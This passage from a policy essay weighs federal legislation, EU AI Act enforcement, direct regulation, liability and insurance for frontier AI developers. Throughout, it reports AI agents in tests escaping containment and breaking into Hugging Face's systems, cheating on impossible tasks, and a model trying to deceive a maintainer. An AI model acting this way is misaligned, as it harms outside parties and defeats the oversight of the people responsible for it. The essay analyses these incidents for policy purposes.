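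The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

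A developer usually could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, so a mistaken order could halt a company's work for weeks before a judge examined it. As long as the Secretary uses the power only in true emergencies, that seems better than letting a developer keep running a model that may be about to cause a catastrophe while a court hears the challenge.

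The procedure would also restrain the government. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That partly addresses the Cato Institute's worry about powers without clear limits. But officials could still act on other grounds, and they might avoid the procedure by describing a safety decision as a matter of trade or national security.

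### Preemption and the November rewrite

The bill's sponsors offered developers one set of federal rules in exchange for accepting oversight. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, has been the most disputed part of this offer.

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed it in June, in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption of state laws. They warned that a freeze would limit their ability to act while the technology was advancing quickly.

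The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than that draft, which its sponsors used as their source. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, including ordinary liability rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's office credits the narrower scope with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

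But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so its preemption would last until Congress repealed it. Some people in the debate have overlooked this change. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was still criticising a three-year provision at the December panel, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) finds that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar the core of any similar law, though not its protections for children.

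The argument for a single standard is that conflicting state rules waste money. Schruers's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, but the FRONTIER Act would displace only rules about catastrophic risk, so it would save much less, if anything. Schruers also worries about costs to small businesses, but few of them train models with 10^26 operations.

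The case against preemption is stronger when the federal system is untested. If federal licensing turned out to be lax, no state could require better verifiers, and Congress would have less evidence about what works. The preemption clause also has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks and possibly longer to hire verifiers, so for a time neither state nor federal rules might apply. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants audits for all frontier developers, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, but it asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

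On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes her aim as "to create a federal floor". A state could then require a licensed verifier for a company like Halden, or set a stricter test than the federal comparison of benefits and risks. Developers would lose the single set of rules they were meant to get in exchange, although they would still have common minimum rules.

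*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

The original bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte then hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

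Democrats will then hold 56 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 votes most bills need. They also lack the two-thirds majorities to override a veto, and AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If Trahan loses Obernolte, she could therefore lose more than one vote. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a federal floor. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

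## The case for direct public regulation

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could see a developer's unredacted records only because a federal official could punish the developer for refusing. Supporters of direct regulation want the government to use that power itself, through a public authority that could make binding rules, inspect developers, order changes and stop dangerous work.

The clearest reason for direct public regulation is that a regulator can insist on access that a private evaluator can only ask for. When OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face attack, it chose the period they could study. The European Commission, by contrast, did not have to accept what companies offered. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported that OpenAI and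 Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

A law also binds every competitor at once. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals had made no such promise. A common rule would have removed that reason, at least among developers the law covered. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as saying that even the companies' own staff "feel powerless to control the pace of change".

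A regulator is accountable, through an elected government, to the people who bear the risk, while a developer answers to its owners and a verifier needs to keep its clients. This advantage weakens when the harm crosses a border. For example, no American agency would have owed Australians an explanation when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

Finally, a public authority can stop an activity before anyone is harmed. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion essay in Common Dreams, points out that insurance and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the essay calls for licensing, independent testing and a legal power to halt work beforehand. The argument is weaker for an ordinary break-in, since OpenAI could afford to compensate Hugging Face in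 full. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, limits set in advance are preferable for smaller harms too if developers are overconfident.

Courts can also compel evidence and order a company to stop, but usually only after somebody brings a case.

### Disclosure, inspection and prior approval

Public rules vary in how demanding they are. A disclosure law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide most of its content. Under an inspection regime, officials check whether the developer's precautions are adequate and penalise it if they aren't. Under a prior approval regime, a developer can't go ahead with an activity, such as a release or a large training run, until a public authority agrees to it.

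The invented containment example shows how much inspection can add. In that example, extra containment cost the developer $640,000 more than the developer gained from it, and it lowered the chance of a breach by 1.8 percentage points. If a law fined the developer only after a breach, the fine would have to be about $36 million ($640,000 divided by 0.018) to make the containment worth buying for the developer.

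Suppose the law requires the containment, and an inspector can fine the developer for leaving it out even if nothing has gone wrong. A fine of $1 million is then enough, provided that inspectors catch the omission at least 64% of the time. A smaller fine can work under inspection because inspectors can find a missing precaution in any test, while breaches are rare. Inspection also works on an overconfident developer, which may not believe that a breach will happen but can still expect an inspector to visit. But officials have to know which precautions to require.

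### What the American state laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly disclosure laws. The table's Illinois entries rely on Zweifel-Keegan's commentary *A view from DC*, which describes the three laws as similar in scope. A dash means the commentary doesn't give the detail.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
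| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Those above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Similar to the other two |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Must publish one and follow it | Transparency duties similar to the other two |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
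| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Between $1 million and $3 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | — |
| Internal use of models | The framework must cover catastrophic risk from it | The framework must cover catastrophic risk from it | — |

California's law also covers unreleased models. A large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but the company's framework would still have to address a model of that kind.

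The law does little about the attack itself, because its threshold for catastrophic risk is as high as the FRONTIER Act's. A developer can comply with the law without any plan for keeping a test out of one company's servers. It doesn't have to publish its detailed report on a new model until it releases the model. The state also relies heavily on what the developer writes, which can be as little as Anthropic wrote in its compliance document.

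Illinois's audit requirement goes further, though a private auditor does the checking. The penalties in all three states are small. Meridian, the invented company with revenue of $30 billion over three years, takes in $1 million in less than an hour. A fine of that size might support frequent inspections but is far too small to deter a rare breach by itself.

### The European Union's duties and the Code of Practice

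The EU's AI Act has a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures could harm people or markets on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, sets out the extra duties. The developer must:

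- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

A developer can't avoid these duties by making its model openly available. They took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market.

The Act's wording is broad, so the EU also published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Arab48 notes that the Code is a way to show compliance and doesn't replace the law.

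The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, evaluates its model at set points during development, and sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market. As in voluntary self-governance, each company still defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, but it must justify that level to the AI Office, which can reject the explanation and investigate.

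The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, explains that the Commission can require documents from a developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the developer's model. The Act also lets the Commission ask for access to the model, including source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news agency report, the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meridian, 3% would be $300 million, well above the $36 million needed to make containment worthwhile in the invented example, although the Commission would have to be willing to impose a substantial part of it.

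### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because a regulator that relies on the developer's documents may never learn what to ask for.

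Far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer questions about safety, although the Commission often cites its requests to more than 30 as evidence that the law works. Mondaq reports that the requests to this group were about copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission sent separate requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring to developers of some of the most advanced models.

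The requests about the break-ins followed in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had since changed their risk assessments. It received their answers on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not fined anyone.

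### Whether European law reaches a failed test

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase means deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI believed its July test was isolated from the world.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, conclude that the law leaves Europeans "unprotected" from dangerous tests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes him as saying that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and the EU's internal market suffers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower-sounding version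 from another Commission official, who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

If the law applies only after an escape, the Commission can punish a breach but can't inspect a developer's containment beforehand. Another reading would protect outsiders better. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks of developing them as well as selling them, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under that reading, the Commission could ask a developer, before anything goes wrong, how it isolates its tests.

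OpenAI would have two good answers. First, it could argue that the duties never applied to the model behind most of the agents in the attack, because it never put that model on the market. Only about 5% of the agents came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. Second, OpenAI could deny that a break-in at one company is a systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that the same weakness could have caused much wider harm, which is plausible given the access the agents gained. No court has ruled on either point.

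### Approval before release or development

Neither the three state laws nor the EU's rules on general-purpose models require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Zweifel-Keegan points out that even the federal draft behind the FRONTIER Act gave no agency a veto over releases.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and would ban the release of "superintelligence". The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and enter secured systems without authorisation. Some current models already have both abilities to a degree, so the ban could apply sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests.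 Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

Requiring approval before release, as regulators do for medicines and aircraft, would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, because they happened during tests. It might even lead to more break-ins, since a developer that has to prove its model safe has more reason to run realistic tests with the safeguards off. A law that requires approval before release therefore needs separate rules to make the testing safe.

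Approval could also come earlier, before a large training run or wide internal use. Before training, the authority would have to judge the developer's plans and precautions because there would be no model to test. It could approve training in stages, allowing a run to continue past a set point only if the results so far were acceptable. Earlier approval would protect outsiders better, but it would give officials great influence over research whose benefits are hard to predict.

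An authority with this power can be too strict as well as too lax. Officials take the blame when a product they approved does harm, while the people who would have benefited from a delayed product seldom know what they missed. This gives officials a reason to be slow. For most software, that would be reason enough not to require prior approval. The objection is weaker where a mistaken approval could cause an irreversible disaster, and the practical question is whether an authority could identify those cases.

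### Which tests should public bodies run?

A government could hire private auditors for some checks and do others itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine existing systems of inspection and audit for guidance, most of them American. The systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

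For each system, Stein and colleagues estimated seven features of the industry and its audits, including how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. Where direct measures didn't exist, they used rough stand-ins, such as specialists' salaries for the rarity of the necessary skills and the number of news results for public concern. They then compared these features with how large a role public bodies play in writing the tests, collecting evidence, judging it and supervising other auditors.

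Public bodies do more of the checking themselves where risks are severe, claims are hard to verify, information is sensitive and a few companies dominate. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation are the main examples. Private auditors do most of the checking of radio devices and company accounts, where there are many more products or companies and a single mistake usually does less damage.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. A government first asks whether an audit is so critical that the auditor must be independent of the company. It then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Finally, it chooses the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

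For AI, the procedure leads to different auditors for different checks. Private auditors under public supervision could review a developer's management and most of its security, because other industries have established methods for this. They could also run standard black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run the deepest tests of critical risks. These include white-box tests, which examine a model's internal workings, and grey-box tests, which give the tester partial access to them.

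The main reasons for direct public regulation are independence and secrecy. In-depth safety tests have no settled method, so a lenient auditor can more easily reach the answer its client wants. The results can also be too dangerous to share widely. There are so few frontier developers that a public body could plausibly keep up with the number of tests.

The study doesn't measure whether any of the nine systems works well. It assumes that established arrangements broadly suit their industries, so it is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. Aviation shows that an industry can have a strong public regulator on paper while the company does much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

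The order in which some of these systems developed may be a more useful finding for AI. In aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical products, among others, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information. That let them write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. Licensing private verifiers at the start would reverse this order and leave officials supervising tests they had never learned to run.

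### Whether governments have enough expertise

The most serious practical objection is that governments lack the people and equipment. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, warning that only those with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold developers to account. The EU's AI Office employs about 125 people across all its work, which Benifei thinks is far too few.

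Stein and colleagues estimate that an authority in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff. They call this a first approximation, but a rough calculation suggests it is about right. They expect examining a model for a single threat to need up to a dozen auditors. If twelve auditors spent a month on each threat, and the authority examined three threats in each of four major models a year from six developers, the work would take 864 person-months, or 72 full-time auditors. That doesn't include staff who inspect companies, write rules or handle appeals. Repeating the examinations after every weekly update would require 936 auditors. Public testing is therefore feasible for major models, but officials would have to rely on developers or private auditors for most smaller changes.

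Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to direct regulation. The June draft of the federal bill would have given CAISI, the American testing body, $100 million a year. Six developers large enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would together spend at least $20 billion a year on AI, so a levy of half a percent on that spending would raise the same amount. A law could also make developers provide the computing power for official tests. Hiring is harder, because public pay scales can't match what the companies offer. But the British government attracted researchers to what became the AI Security Institute with £100 million of initial funding and an unusual mission, which suggests that pay isn't their only consideration.

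Skilled staff still need access to the models they test. The British institute has no legal power to demand it and relies on agreements with developers. Even a strong law does not always secure access. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation to test Anthropic's Mythos because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official thought this could happen again. A regulator can compel a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market to provide access, but the developer's own government may still prevent it.

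### Outdated rules and improvised ones

Legislators can help rules stay current by putting lasting duties in the statute and technical details in guidance, as the EU did with its Code. This works less well when a basic assumption behind the statute becomes outdated. When the EU agreed the AI Act in 2024, lawmakers worried mainly about what AI would do once it was on the market. The Act's exemption for testing made sense on that assumption, but two years later it had become a large gap.

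But governments intervene even when they have no suitable law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe how informal negotiations ended two federal restrictions within weeks: the June export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and a limit that the White House had reportedly sought on an OpenAI release. The public had no way to judge whether the danger had passed. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up an expert agency instead. Their comparison weakens the objection that rules are slow and outdated, because the realistic alternative may be a hurried decision under a law written for something else.

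### Industry influence

Companies may gain too much influence over the authority meant to control them, which economists call regulatory capture. This can start before the authority exists. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI law. Legislators removed its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its requirement for impact assessments.

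Lobbyists who could capture a regulator could also influence the licensing rules for private verifiers or liability law, so any system should be designed carefully to guard against capture. Direct regulation does concentrate the risk, because a company that wins over one agency may face no other check. Complaint channels, published decisions and a right for injured outsiders to sue would all make capture less rewarding.

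Political pressure may be a bigger danger than lobbying. In March 2026, the White House told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. A regulator with all the legal powers it needs may still hesitate to use them against companies that a powerful government protects.

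### Smaller companies

Compliance costs are hardest on small companies, because a safety framework costs about as much to write for one customer as for a million. To limit this burden, the state laws apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As a result, Halden, the invented company with little revenue and $12 billion in spending, does not have to publish a framework.

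The EU's threshold depends mainly on computing power, so Halden would have the full set of duties if it offered its model in Europe. This matches the danger better, but the penalties are poorly suited to small companies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so Halden could in theory owe more than its yearly revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and a company that can spend billions on training can probably afford a competent safety team. The objection is much stronger for a university group or a start-up, but few of either will come near the threshold soon.

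### The British institute's failed test

The Mythos 5 incident is awkward for supporters of direct regulation because it happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. If public bodies run the deepest and most dangerous tests, as Stein and colleagues recommend, they will also take on the greatest risk of accidents. Stein and colleagues judge auditors on their independence, resources, competence and access, but have no separate criterion for whether they can run a hazardous test safely.

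Supporters can reply that the case concerns a government's ability to run tests, not its ability to regulate them. The institute is a research body that doesn't license or punish developers, and no regulator was supervising its test. A government could accept that its own testers make mistakes and still be the right body to set limits for everyone, provided the limits also apply to its testers.

Direct public regulation requires keeping testing separate from investigation. An agency that runs hacking tests and also investigates failed ones has a reason to go easy on itself, much as a developer does. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

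## The case for liability and insurance

A court can wait until something goes wrong and then make the developer pay, whereas an inspector or a verifier has to judge the developer's precautions before a test. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it does to outsiders has a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions that no official has thought of. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), adds that liability grows automatically with the risk. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap ones.

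Before July 2026, a regulation might have required OpenAI to cut its hacking tests off from the internet, which OpenAI believed it had already done. A developer worried about paying for damage could also have monitored how its agents used the internal package service and removed the impossible tasks on which most of the cheating began.

American law doesn't yet make AI developers pay for all the harm they cause. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer took too little care and that this caused the harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that developers are liable only for omitting well-established precautions that plaintiffs can prove would have helped. Few precautions are well established in AI testing. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting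 Company, wants developers to be strictly and exclusively liable for the gravest AI risks because they can avoid the harm most cheaply (restated in Trout 2024).

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how many tests a developer runs. In the invented containment example, suppose a court would treat the $1 million of extra containment as reasonable care. Under negligence, the developer buys it and owes outsiders nothing for the remaining 0.2% chance of a $100 million breach. It would therefore run a test worth $1.1 million to it, even though the containment and the remaining risk together cost $1.2 million. Strict liability would deter that test, but it could also deter tests that mainly benefit other people.

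### Shavell's comparison applied to a failed test

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after an accident with rules that apply beforehand. He identified four considerations that determine which works better:

1. whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk and the ways to reduce it;
2. whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
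3. whether someone would actually sue;
4. how much each system costs to run.

Shavell thought that knowledge and running costs generally favour liability, while the other two favour regulation.

A developer normally knows far more than a regulator about its own model, although OpenAI's missed warnings show that this knowledge may not reach the people in charge. A court also has to learn enough to judge the case afterwards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on safety documentation, warns that the secrecy of frontier development makes it hard to check safety claims or establish who should pay. Strict liability eases this problem, because a court needs to know whose model did the damage but not which precautions the developer should have taken.

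OpenAI could pay for the damage from a break-in at one company, but a smaller developer might not be able to. Suppose Halden, the invented company with little revenue, has $50 million left when it considers the extra containment. It can't lose more than that, so the containment reduces its expected losses by at most $900,000, and it doesn't spend the $1 million. A large enough disaster would put every developer in Halden's position. A high valuation also doesn't guarantee that money will be available for victims. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of that.

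To sue, a victim has to notice the intrusion, find out who was responsible, and have losses large enough to justify the legal costs. Hugging Face noticed its intrusion because it had good detection, but it needed OpenAI's help to find out who was responsible. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive lost little that a court could measure. Public officials can sue when no victim will, and they have shown interest. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that it was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

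Liability can cost less to run than inspection, because courts spend money only when someone brings a claim, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. The saving is large in an industry with thousands of firms and rare accidents, but small when there are only about six developers to inspect. A lawsuit that depends on the records of tens of thousands of agents will also be expensive.

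Liability therefore works well for a break-in that someone can trace to a rich developer, but poorly for hidden breaches and catastrophes. Shavell thought a government could use both liability and regulation. In a second article from 1984, he showed that regulators who can also rely on liability should set a lower minimum standard than they otherwise would, because the threat of lawsuits will push the riskiest companies to exceed it.

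### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that this made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. As of late November, no court had ruled on these allegations.

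The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a break-in, so it is hard to judge how serious the incidents were without the details. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding those details and of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

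Bonta relies on two laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under it the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety and let its agents enter other people's systems. The second covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and under it the state argues that the potential harm to internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This is close to the economist's argument about externalities.

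OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed a few identifiable companies, not the public at large. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid marketing. The lead paint case helps explain why California so strongly emphasizes what OpenAI knew.

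The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, which is how California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

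A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. It would apply before the next accident, so the judge would do some of a regulator's work, though for only one company and without a regulator's staff.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the company's published investigations, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. His objection doesn't address the alleged carelessness, but it does identify a weakness of lawsuits. An order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, which could go on testing as before.

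That month, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a private lawsuit in the same court under the Unfair Competition Law against more companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they use the developers' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence and allege that none has a realistic plan to prevent further harm. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property themselves, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs under this law since 2004.

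### Why laws that require intent fit badly

Most hacking laws depend on what a person intended. The main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require someone to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, or to send damaging code knowingly. OpenAI described its agents as able to take dangerous actions "that no human directed", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, a prosecutor would struggle to prove the offence. This partly answers Schneier's question about why the authorities have not charged the company.

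When an employee hacks a competitor for an employer's benefit, the law can often attribute the employee's guilty intent to the company. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so its intent doesn't count. The agent's description of its attack as "arguably unauthorized" is evidence of its own reasoning, but not of what anyone at OpenAI intended.

A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI's staff knew by 27 June that agents were reaching the wider network. That may show carelessness or even recklessness, but neither is the same as intending to break into someone's computer. The prosecutor's argument would grow stronger with each further break-in, because a developer that keeps running a test after several of them can hardly claim to be surprised by the next.

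California's approach avoids much of this difficulty. A company can break the state's Unfair Competition Law by making a statement that is likely to mislead people, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. But the part of the law that covers "unlawful" practices depends on violations of other laws, so if the state relied on a hacking statute, it might still have to prove intent. Legislators could fix this by making developers pay for the harm their models cause regardless of intent, while keeping criminal punishment for people who mean to cause harm.

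### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed very little about its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A spokesperson acknowledged the investigation on 30 September, Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about potential consumer protection violations. Axios reported that the subpoenas asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that other organisations would receive subpoenas later. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* attributes those details to Axios, not the agency. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

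The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, so it could take up a misleading safety promise made to ChatGPT users. Its powers fit less easily when the victim is a company that had never dealt with OpenAI. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, although it can seek an order and penalise later breaches.

### Compulsory insurance

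Lawsuits leave developers to estimate their own risk, which is a problem if they are overconfident. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers have more reason to estimate the risk accurately. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. The insurers would assess each developer, set the premium and make cover conditional on particular precautions. Developers would get no immunity in exchange.

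Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk when the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights, or found abilities beyond those already tested. Ordinary updates would not require a new policy. Weil thinks Congress could add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

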